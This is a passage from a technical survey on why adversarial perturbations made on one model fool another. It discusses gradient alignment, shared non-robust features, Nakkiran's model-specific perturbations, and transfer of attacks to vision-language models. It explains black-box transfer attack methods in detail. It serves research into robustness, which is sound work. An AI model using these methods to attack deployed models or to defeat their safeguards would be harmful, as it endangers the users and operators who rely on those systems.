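All of this measures how robust the complete defence is, but not whether the extra checks are responsible. To find out, the tester could add the checks one at a time and record the smallest perturbation that fools them all. If the checks are equally difficult and their gradients are perpendicular, the perturbation's ℓ2 length should grow as √n, where n is the number of checks. If the length levels off after two or three checks, the rest probably share the same sensitive directions. If it grows much faster than √n, the gradients may oppose each other, or the attack may be failing. Measuring the angles between the gradients, both at the original image and along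 the perturbation's path, would help distinguish these explanations.

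## Why do perturbations made for one model fool another?

An attacker who can't compute the target model's gradient can step along the source model's gradient instead. To first order, the step fools the target if the angle θ between the two gradients satisfies

cos θ ≥ γ / (ε‖g‖)

Here g is the target's gradient, ε is the length of the step, and γ is the rise in loss that makes the target's prediction wrong. The right-hand side is the target's required cosine, α, so the source's gradient only has to lie inside the cone of directions that fool the target. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is ε/10 from the target's boundary, which makes α = 0.1. If the two gradients have a cosine of 0.2, a step along the source's gradient goes twice as far towards the boundary as needed. A step in an unrelated direction, with a typical cosine of 0.018, covers less than a fifth of the distance.

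Whether a perturbation transfers depends on its size as well as the angle between the two models' gradients. If both boundaries are flat and equally far away, a perturbation just large enough to fool the source will fool the target only if the gradients point in exactly the same direction. For example, a second four-pixel classifier with margin C + 3R instead of C + 5R has a gradient whose cosine with the first classifier's is 0.99, but its boundary is 0.19 away instead of 0.157. A step of 0.16 along the first classifier's gradient fools only the first classifier, while a step of 0.2 fools both.

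### Transfer between nearly perpendicular gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that perturbations transfer because they align closely with the weight vectors of different models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, looked for this alignment in five ImageNet networks and found almost none. They averaged the cosine between two networks' gradients over 100 images that all five networks classified correctly. The average was 0.03–0.04 for pairs of ResNets and 0.01–0.02 for pairs that included VGG-16 or GoogLeNet.

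Perturbations still transferred, as long as they were large. The table gives their size as the root mean square change in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

| Perturbation | Size | Accuracy of the source network | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated search, small steps | 1.2–1.6 | 0% | 84–100% |
| Repeated search, large steps | about 23 | 0% | 5–39% |
| One step along the gradient | about 23.5 | 1–5% | 7–25% |
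| Random noise | 23.6 | no source | 67–86% |

The first-order condition can explain much of this. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of size 23.5 moves an image as far towards the target's boundary as a step of 0.47 along the target's own gradient. The small perturbations in the first row fooled their source networks at sizes of 1.2–1.6, and the search did not minimize their size, so many boundaries could well lie within 0.5 of the images. At a size of 1.25, the same cosine gives an equivalent step of only 0.025, which is consistent with the near absence of transfer.

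A cosine of 0.02 is also larger than chance would produce. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, and positive and negative cosines would cancel in an average over 100 images.

The condition is only part of the explanation, though. A change of 23 per pixel value is nearly three times the usual limit of 8, and random noise of that size alone made 14–33% of predictions wrong. The gradient at the original image also predicts the loss poorly over such a distance. For one photograph of an anemone fish, Liu and colleagues mapped the predictions on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Stepping against the gradient reached the decision boundary much sooner than stepping in the random direction, even though it should have made the correct label safer.

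On that plane, the boundaries around the correct label nearly coincided for all five networks, even though their gradients were almost perpendicular. VGG-16 alone had a small hole of wrong predictions inside the correct region. A short perturbation that ends in such a hole fools VGG-16 and no other network, while a longer one can cross the boundary that all five share. (This is one plane through one image, and crossing a shared boundary guarantees only some wrong label. With a single source network, a label chosen by the attacker carried over to another network at most 5% of the time.)

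Combining several source networks should improve the alignment. Suppose k source gradients have equal lengths, and a cosine of ρ with each other and with the target's gradient. Their sum then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

√k · ρ / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is about √k·ρ when ρ is small. Four sources therefore roughly double the cosine, and a step half as long should do the same harm. When Liu and colleagues took one gradient step against four networks together, the fifth was 19–23% accurate at a size of 17. Single sources needed a size of 23.5 for about the same effect, so the saving was about a quarter rather than half. VGG-16 may have dominated the combined gradient, because its accuracy fell to 1–2% whenever it was among the four, while the others kept 6–17%. A repeated search against four networks worked much better, leaving the fifth only 0–6% accurate at the same size.

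### Good sources and weak targets

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the same first-order formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and used it to compare models. To first order, a direct attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε raises the target's loss by ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. A transferred attack raises the loss by this amount multiplied by the cosine between the two models' gradients.

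Under an ℓ∞ budget, the step follows the signs of the source's gradient s, and its effect on the target is sign(s)·g / ‖g‖₁ of the direct attack's effect, where g is the target's gradient. If the signs of s and g agree on pixels that hold 60% of the target's total absolute gradient and disagree on the rest, the transferred step achieves 60 − 40 = 20% of the direct attack's effect.

In the formula, the length of g depends only on the target model, while the cosine depends on both models. Demontis and colleagues added a third quantity, which is how much the source model's loss at a given input varies when they retrain it on a new sample of the same data. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may settle on a peak in the loss that exists only in that particular source model.

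They tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s, training the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 digits. The models included logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks, random forests and support vector machines (SVMs), which fit a boundary with a wide gap on either side. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. All the attacks used the full budget to maximise the loss, instead of stopping at the source's boundary.

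Among the models that gradient attacks can target directly, the strongly regularised version always had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack than the weakly regularised one. Attacks made on strongly regularised models also transferred better. These models' losses varied less between training sets, and their gradients aligned better, on average, with those of the targets. The attacks transferred almost as well when the source models were trained on only a fifth of the source data. Across pairs of models, higher cosine similarity between the gradients was correlated with a higher ratio of transferred to direct attack success, and the correlation was statistically significant.

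Most of these results also held for malware detection on the DREBIN apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but not remove any. However, the results are correlations, and regularisation changes a model's gradient size, alignment and variability together, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Gradient size is also meaningful only within one type of model. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. Multiplying a classifier's scores by ten would make its gradient ten times as long without moving its boundary. The first-order condition compares the cosine with γ/(ε‖g‖), which would stay the same because γ would also grow tenfold.

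Random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, have no useful gradient, yet perturbations made for most other models fooled them on the digits. One tree checked whether a particular pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. On DREBIN, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust. Transfer to a forest evidently depends on how many thresholds the perturbation crosses, which gradient alignment doesn't measure.

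### How close two models' boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues measured transfer without relying on gradients at a single point. They started from a test input, moved in a straight line until one model changed its prediction, and then measured how far along the same line another model changed its own. The gap between the two models' boundaries is the difference between these distances. They used three kinds of line:

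- towards the nearest test input of another class
- along the gradient, or an equivalent attack direction for SVMs
- towards a random input that the model puts in another class

They compared logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network on MNIST and on DREBIN. For most pairs of models and all three kinds of line, the gap was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary. With logistic regression on MNIST, for instance, the boundary was about 4 away in the direction of another class, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it. The models had therefore learned similar boundaries in general, not just in the directions that attacks use. (On DREBIN, the lines passed through fractional values of yes-or-no features, so many of these points correspond to no real app.)

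The SVM was the exception as a source, with much larger gaps to the other models' boundaries along its attack directions. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this was because their SVM used a separate classifier for each digit, trained to distinguish it from all the rest, which changes the direction an attack takes.

For two neural networks on MNIST, the source's boundary was 1.64 away along the gradient, and the average gap between it and the target's boundary was 0.32. The source's perturbation therefore had to be only about 20% longer than the minimum to cross both. If the boundaries were flat and equally close to the digit, this would correspond to a cosine of roughly 0.84 between the gradients, compared with 0.01–0.04 for the ImageNet networks. So perturbations transfer on MNIST because the boundaries are nearly parallel, while transfer on ImageNet seems to depend more on the allowed perturbation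 being large compared with the distance to the boundary.

When the target was an adversarially trained network, the gap rose to 0.63. A perturbation then needed a length of about 2.27 to reach both boundaries, still well below the attack's length of 5. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had hardly moved the boundary and had mostly masked the gradient.

That conclusion is too broad to cover later forms of adversarial training. The methods they cited predate training against PGD, and the adversarially trained networks that Paiton and colleagues measured had boundaries further from the images.

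### A perturbation that needs no source model

If accurate models have similar boundaries, the data may be what makes them similar. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that they computed from the data alone. Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with average inputs μ₊ and μ₋, and let m = (μ₊ − μ₋)/2. The perturbation moves each input a distance ε towards the other class's average:

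r = −εy · m/‖m‖

For a linear classifier with the score w·x + b and equally common classes, the average of y(w·x + b), which measures how firmly the classifier gives the correct answer, is w·m. The perturbation lowers this average by ε(w·m)/‖m‖, so it reaches zero when ε = ‖m‖. Because this length does not depend on w, it works for every linear classifier whose weight vector points even slightly in the direction of m. The length is short when the two class averages are close together.

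Their theorem extends this to classifiers with the score w·φ(x) + b, where φ can be all the layers of a network except the last. Let m_φ be half the difference between the class averages of φ(x), and let Δ be the cosine between w and m_φ. The perturbation changes φ(x) by

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = s·m_φ + t·u

where u is perpendicular to m_φ and has the same length. If Δ is much larger than the classifier's error rate, the theorem guarantees that the perturbation fools the classifier on at least some inputs, provided that

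E[−ys] ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · E[|t|]

This means the earlier layers must turn the shift between class averages in pixel space into a large enough shift between class averages in feature space. The last term accounts for sideways movement, which might push the score back towards the correct label.

The allowance in the published proof is too small. A unit vector perpendicular to m_φ can have a cosine of up to √(1 − Δ²) with w, not 1 − Δ, so the factor should be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ. For the quadratic classifier in the next table, this correction raises the factor from 0.96 to 1.69.

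The experiment used MNIST 3s and 7s with ε = 4. People could still read the digits, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Meets the published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
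| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the shift removed nearly all useful accuracy from three of the four classifiers. The corrected factor doesn't affect the linear classifier, which has no sideways movement, but the quadratic classifier and the fully connected network might not meet the stricter condition. The measured accuracies don't depend on the theorem.

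The convolutional network had the highest Δ but made the fewest mistakes, because its earlier layers didn't preserve the direction of the shift well enough. On all ten digits, with a sign version of the perturbation and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear classifier to 66% for the convolutional network. On DREBIN, changing an average of fewer than ten of the 1,000 features lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a neural network.

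Differences between class averages can therefore explain a lot of transfer between simple models. They explain less for convolutional networks, which matter more for photographs.

### Directions that provably transfer

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that some directions must transfer between linear classifiers, however they were trained. The result applies when a flat boundary can separate the two classes of training points. The max-margin classifier is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. If w* is its weight vector, scaled to length 1, then at any training point with label y, a long enough step along −yw* fools every linear classifier that labels the whole training set correctly.

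1. The vector w* is a weighted sum of training points, w* = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no λᵢ is negative and Σ λᵢyᵢ = 0.
2. Another classifier, with weights w and bias b, labels every training point correctly, so yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for each one. Multiply each of these by λᵢ and add them up. The bias cancels, which leaves w·w* > 0.
3. A step along −yw* therefore lowers the correct label's score at a constant rate, and must eventually make it negative.

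The proof also limits the angle between w and w*. The cosine of this angle is at least the margin of w (the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point) divided by the margin of the max-margin classifier. If w has half the largest possible margin, the cosine is at least 0.5.

But a perturbation in the transferable direction may have to be very long to fool a classifier. For example, suppose one class has training points (0, 1) and (10, 1), and the other has (0, −1). The max-margin classifier uses only the second coordinate, so the transferable direction for the first class is straight down. A classifier with the score x₁ + 0.01x₂ also classifies all three points correctly, but (10, 1) has to move down by about 1,001 to fool it, although moving left by about 10 would be enough. Charles and colleagues claim that a single length works for all such classifiers and all training points,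 but their proof covers only the point nearest to each classifier's boundary.

They also proved a version for two linear classifiers with separate training sets of n points each. With high probability, one direction fools both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each set. Here ρ is the largest share of its own training points that either classifier fails to label correctly with a score of at least 1 in size, B is a limit on the length of the weight vectors, and R is a limit on the length of the inputs. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,790 − 200BR, which is positive only if BR is below 39. A confidently classified point within R/39 of the boundary would push BR above that. At this sample size, the guarantee is therefore empty for classifiers that perturbations of less than about 2.6% of the maximum input length can fool.

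For two-layer ReLU networks that have no negative output weights and predict +1 when the output exceeds a threshold, the guarantee covers only one class. The inputs that such a network labels −1 form a convex region. Let x₋ and x₊ be training points from the two classes, and let v = x₊ − x₋. If the network labels both points correctly, x₊ lies outside the region and a flat boundary separates it from the region. Moving along v from any point in the region approaches that boundary at a constant rate and eventually crosses it. So v eventually fools all such networks that label both points correctly, on every input they correctly label −1.

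This guarantee concerns directions and sets no useful limit on the size of the perturbation. Adding all of v to x₋ gives x₊, which belongs to the other class. The theorem would hold even if only the full step changed the prediction, in which case there would be no adversarial example.

### Why transfer can work in only one direction

The direction v also works on linear classifiers, because the inputs they assign to each class form a convex region too. The reverse can fail. Let (−1, 1) and (1, 1) have the label +1, and let (0, −1) have the label −1. The max-margin classifier checks whether x₂ is positive, so w* points straight up. Now take a network that computes ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(−x₁ − ½) and predicts +1 if the result is positive. It labels all three points correctly but ignores x₂, so moving (0, −1) upwards never changes its prediction. Moving it towards (1, 1) fools both classifiers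 just past the halfway point. (The network printed in the paper misclassifies two of its three training points, but this one makes the same argument.)

Charles and colleagues looked for this asymmetry on MNIST, with 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 10,000 random digits. Perturbations made for the networks fooled other networks and, to a lesser degree, SVMs. Those made for SVMs fooled other SVMs but did little better than random noise against the networks.

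This is compatible with the advice from Demontis and colleagues to use simple sources, because they compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of the same type of model. A well-regularised neural network can be a better source than a poorly regularised one even if a linear SVM is worse than both. The software that Charles and colleagues used for their SVMs also trains a separate classifier for each digit by default, which is the feature that Tramèr and colleagues blamed for poor transfer from their own SVMs. The asymmetry may therefore be partly due to how these SVMs handle ten classes, as well as to their simplicity.

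### Evidence from newer models

The ImageNet cosines come from convolutional networks designed in 2014 and 2015, and the other measurements come from even smaller models that classify digits and apps. None of them involves a vision transformer. Gradient alignment is the explanation with the most support from recent work, but that support is indirect. It comes from the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, where transfer depended on how similarly two networks arranged their features, and from the 2026 physical attacks on several models at once, where gradients conflicted.

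The first-order condition assumes a flat boundary, but Paiton and colleagues measured curved ones in 2026. If the target's boundary bends towards the image in many directions, a perturbation along the source's gradient could cross it even when the cosine between the two models' gradients is too small to cross a flat boundary. The cosine at the original image would then underestimate transfer, as it may have done for the ImageNet networks in 2016.

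## Does transfer depend on models learning the same features?

A perturbation transfers between two models if their gradients point in similar enough directions, but the linear account doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the similarity comes from the data. A non-robust feature predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Because such a feature is a property of the dataset, two networks trained on separate samples are both likely to learn it. A perturbation that reverses the feature for one network should then cause the other to misclassify the input too.

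### Training on the wrong labels

If perturbations contain features that predict the label, a new network should be able to learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list, so that all dogs become frogs.
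3. Use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the classifier predict the target class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per input value if spread evenly.
4. Relabel the perturbed image as the target class. To a person, the new training set now contains pictures of dogs labelled "frog".
5. Train a new network on this set and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet, with a budget of 3.

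| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups are dog breeds, so accuracy on dogs probably dominates them.

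The four-pixel image shows why the two ways of choosing targets differ. The earlier perturbation left the column difference C at 0.6 but changed the row difference R from 0.2 to −0.2. If we relabel the result "right", C goes with the wrong label, but a negative R goes with "right" on ordinary images too. A new classifier will therefore get clean images right if it learns from R and wrong if it learns from C. With random targets, C has no relation to the new labels, so only R helps predict them. With the fixed rule, both C and R predict the new labels. If the other images resemble this one or its mirror image, a simple linear classifier would then rely mostly on C, because C varies more, and would fail on clean images.

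A network that used only visible features under the fixed rule would call every clean dog a frog and score 0%, so the 43.7% is more impressive than the higher score from the random version. The random version is also open to the objection that its perturbations might nudge the robust features slightly towards the target and so leak some useful information. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate that this leakage accounts for only a small amount of accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a slight nudge should not help much, because the robust features point firmly to the wrong class.

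In 2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the result for both versions on CIFAR-10, reporting 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They rebuilt each training image by starting from an unrelated image and adjusting it to produce nearly the same last-layer activations as the original in an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images was 21.9% accurate under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.9% for adversarial training. Changing the data alone therefore gave some robustness, but less than a third of what adversarial training achieved. The 2026 replication found an even larger gap at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 2.0% accuracy for training on the rebuilt images and 61.6%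 for adversarial training. It attributes the gap to non-robust features that survived in the rebuilt images.

### From useful patterns to transfer

In the relabelling experiment, a new network learns from perturbations made on another. To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. Architectures that scored higher on clean test images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after ordinary training. This is expected if the models share features, since an architecture that readily learns the ResNet-50's features should both benefit from them in training and be fooled when an attacker reverses them.

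However, the experiment covers only five architectures and compares whole networks instead of individual features. An architecture that processes images much like a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for several reasons at once.

There is also a problem with the definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For a linear feature a·x, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation with the label under attack is

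ordinary correlation − ε · ‖a‖* / (standard deviation of a·x)

where ‖a‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a·x. Suppose R had no relation to the label in the four-pixel task. The quantity C + 5R would still correlate with the label through C, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 could lower it by 2.0, which is more than enough to reverse the correlation. By the definition it is a useful, non-robust feature, although nothing useful in it is fragile.

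Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. In this example, the perturbation would reverse only R, which predicts nothing on clean images, leaving C paired with the wrong label. A network trained on the relabelled images would do no better than chance on clean ones, but the networks in the experiment did far better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the definition alone suggests.

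*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that the fragile patterns might be small but highly predictive parts of things that people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. Different networks would then plausibly learn the same ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposed a stricter test of usefulness, based on whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone, and found that it can't. Transfer doesn't require features to be that broadly useful, however, because two classifiers trained on the same labels could share a pattern that only helps predict those labels.

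### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations without any shared features. He trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. The search then minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over the ten others of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the attacked network, t is the target class and y is the correct class. The first term pushes f towards the target, and the other term keeps the ten other networks correct. He tested the results on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the search and counted a transfer only if it predicted the same target.

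| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Ten extra demands hardly reduced the attack's success. The linear account explains how this can happen. Suppose the gradients of all the networks have the same length and a cosine of ρ with each other. A step that leaves n other networks' margins unchanged must be perpendicular to their gradients, so only the remaining part of the attacked network's gradient is available. By Pythagoras's theorem, that part has a length of

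√( 1 − nρ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

as a share of the whole gradient. For an invented value of ρ = 0.5 and ten other networks, this is 0.74, so the step has to be only 35% longer than an ordinary attack. Leaving ten networks alone is much cheaper than fooling ten networks with unrelated gradients.

The same calculation shows why the perturbation also fails on a network that took no part in the search. The cosine between the restricted step and a new network's gradient is

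ρ(1 − ρ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

divided by the length above. For ρ = 0.5, avoiding one other network lowers this cosine from 0.5 to 0.29, and avoiding ten lowers it to 0.06. Any one network's gradient combines a shared part with a part of its own. Averaged over ten networks, the individual parts mostly cancel, so a step that avoids all ten avoids nearly everything that the networks have in common.

### Can a new network learn from these perturbations?

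Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A network that learned from the perturbations would predict the correct class on clean images, while one that learned from the visible content would predict the next class in the list.

| Perturbations in the training set | Predicts the correct class | Predicts the next class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
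| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the real task from the perturbations that didn't transfer. But under the fixed rule, the visible content competes with the perturbation, so the network might not learn a weak but useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* used Nakkiran's method with the random version, which removes that competition. The new network scored 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 62.0% for perturbations from ordinary PGD.

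Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image was nearly all black or all white (pixel values near −1 or +1), with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. But after a ResNet18 had learned 10,000 of these images to 99.9% accuracy, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, which forced the network to change its prediction sharply between nearly identical images.

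Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had argued that fixing the flaws in individual models won't eliminate adversarial examples, and they noted that this holds as long as some come from features in the data. They also welcomed the result as further support for the link between learning and transfer, because a new network couldn't learn from the perturbations that didn't transfer. The result also fell close to the trend line from their comparison of five architectures.

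One part of the reply has weaker support. It argues that networks trained on fixed-rule images learn the perturbations better than the visible content, which would be surprising if PGD leaked only a trace of useful features. Nakkiran's PGD results agree for the ℓ2 attack (33.2% against 27.3%) but not for the ℓ∞ attack (23.7% against 40.4%). Which cue the networks learn better evidently depends on the norm, the budget and the training.

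Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary attacks use patterns from which another network can learn the task. Nakkiran showed that an attacker can avoid those patterns, and that the resulting perturbations are specific to one network. Neither result establishes how much of an ordinary attack consists of learnable patterns and how much is specific to one network.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimated that proportion by checking how much a perturbation changed the average prediction of four other networks, trained identically from different starting weights. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 changed it by less than a tenth of the typical difference between images of the two classes. At 8/255, 0.2% did. Since this measure is a form of transfer, it can't independently confirm that shared features cause transfer. The results do suggest that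 at the usual budget, PGD rarely finds perturbations like Nakkiran's unless it is designed to.

### Accurate, vulnerable and different

Vulnerability alone does not cause transfer, because two models can be accurate and vulnerable without being fooled by each other's adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two pixels in images of handwritten 3s and 7s. Before the change, their linear and quadratic classifiers were both over 98% accurate, and perturbations often transferred between them.

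Afterwards, the quadratic classifier relied on the product of the two pixels, which the linear classifier ignored. Both were still easy to fool, but flipping the sign of one pixel worked only on the quadratic classifier, and an ordinary gradient perturbation worked only on the linear one.

Tramèr and colleagues also describe a simpler case, in which two models use separate sets of inputs. Their gradients have a cosine of zero, so perturbations don't transfer between them. Perturbations computed on a third model that uses both sets could still fool the other two. If the third model's gradient is the sum of the other two, and those two are equally long, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Transfer should therefore vary with how much models' features overlap.

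The pixel pattern was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset separates models so cleanly. Their experiment shows that vulnerability alone is not enough for adversarial examples to transfer. The result is consistent with shared features causing transfer, because transfer stopped when the models came to rely on different features.

### The same features in a different arrangement

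Two networks that represent the same features may still be vulnerable to different perturbations, because interference depends on how the feature directions are arranged. In the earlier pentagon, with five classes in a plane, the best attack from class 0 to class 1 changed the five inputs in proportion to −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. Suppose another network has the same pentagon but the classes are in a different order, so that consecutive classes are 144° apart instead of 72°. Its best attack from class 0 to class 1 changes the inputs in proportion to −1.81, 1.81, −1.12, 0 and 1.12. The two attacks are orthogonal, and each leaves the other network's activation vector unchanged, so none of that network's logits change.

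Stevinson and colleagues tested how the arrangement of features affects transfer by varying the correlations between inputs in their toy task. Features that are often active together interfere more often, so training tends to arrange them to reduce this interference. Stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements. For each type of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds.

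| Correlations in the training data | Resulting arrangement of classes | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Differs widely between networks | 5% ± 5% |
| Each class tends to be active with one partner | Partners at right angles, the rest free | 33% ± 18% |
| Neighbouring classes around a circle tend to be active together | Same order around the circle, apart from rotation | 98% ± 11% |

All these networks were trained for the same task and had the same number of classes and dimensions within each comparison, so a shared task isn't enough for transfer. But the correlations changed the training data as well as the arrangement, and may also have affected how close the inputs lay to the boundary. A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and compare networks that happened to end up with similar or different arrangements.

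### Why rotation makes no difference

Two networks can have the same arrangement without sharing any direction, because one arrangement may be a rotation of the other. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best input perturbation is then the same for both. Their toy network turns an input x into the activation vector W_e x, and class c has the weight vector w_c. The best ℓ2 perturbation from class j to class k is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), as derived earlier.

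1. Let Q be a rotation or reflection, which means that QᵀQ = I, the identity matrix.
2. Rotate everything in the hidden layer. The encoder becomes QW_e, and each weight vector becomes Qw_c.
3. The best perturbation for the rotated network is proportional to (QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j).
4. Since QᵀQ = I, this equals W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), the best perturbation for the original network.

The same cancellation applies to the logits, because (Qw_c)·(QW_e x) = w_c·(W_e x). The two networks therefore compute the same function of the input, and every input perturbation has the same effect on both. The theorem covers only exact rotations, so the evidence for how quickly transfer falls as two arrangements become less similar comes from the experiment.

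The rotated networks have identical features as functions of the input, but the directions of those features in activation space can all differ. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that if an attacker adds the perturbation directly to the activations, a random rotation nearly always ruins the attack in a layer with many dimensions. Input perturbations therefore transfer only if the models respond similarly to the input, and activation perturbations also need the models' feature directions to line up.

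Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers with different random seeds arranged their class directions similarly. They measured the cosine between each pair of class directions within a network, then correlated these cosines across networks. On CIFAR-10, the correlation ranged from 0.99 with the narrowest final layer to 0.80 with the widest. Directions for similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. Shared arrangements are therefore a plausible cause of transfer between real classifiers, but the rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come from the toy networks.

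Ilyas and colleagues argue that whether a feature is fragile depends on the pattern itself and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue instead that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction interferes with the decision. Both groups agree that the data can make separately trained networks vulnerable in the same way.

### Tests on larger models

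Adversarial training is another way to test the account, because it changes which features a network uses. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared varied image models and found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made on ordinary ones, and transferred best to other adversarially trained networks. The paper suggests that adversarial training moves different architectures towards the same, more meaningful features. In their 2014 experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar advantage for perturbations made on adversarially trained networks.

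*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found the same pattern in vision-language models, which use an encoder to turn an image into vectors and can answer questions about it. Perturbations made on CLIP, a widely used encoder without adversarial training, almost never transferred to models with robust encoders. Perturbations made on one robust encoder transferred consistently better to models with a different robust encoder.

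Robust models usually take larger perturbations to fool, so the failure of CLIP's perturbations against them is weak evidence by itself. Perturbations from other robust encoders did fool the same kind of target, which is more informative because it shows that the choice of source model matters. The robust encoders were also sensitive to similar regions of the image, while CLIP's sensitive regions barely overlapped with theirs. But overlapping regions don't prove that the features are the same, because two encoders could both be sensitive to a dog's face and still respond to different patterns in it.

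These results also make it harder to attribute transfer to non-robust features alone. Adversarial training suppresses such features, yet transfer between adversarially trained networks is unusually strong. Both findings could hold if features are robust only up to a certain perturbation size. A larger perturbation can then change a feature that several robust networks rely on, and it should cause errors in all of them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measured the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that manipulated features shared across separately trained networks on CIFAR-10. It averaged about 3/255 for ordinary networks and 13/255 for adversarially trained ones.

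Gupta and colleagues' experiments on language and vision-language models broadly agree. Text attacks made on some vision-language models also worked on others, though success varied widely. Transfer may have been stronger between models built on the same language model. Attacks on the models' internal representations transferred only when those representations were closely aligned.

All of this evidence relates transfer to measures of similarity between models, so it is less direct than training a new model on the perturbations. A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that repeated the relabelling experiment on a large language or vision-language model.

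## Which perturbations fail to transfer?

One perturbation often fools several models that share features. Transfer is harder when the attack must produce one chosen label or change many internal features in a particular way. The target model must then respond to the perturbation much as the source model did, which is a stricter condition than having a decision boundary in the same place.

### One chosen label instead of any wrong one

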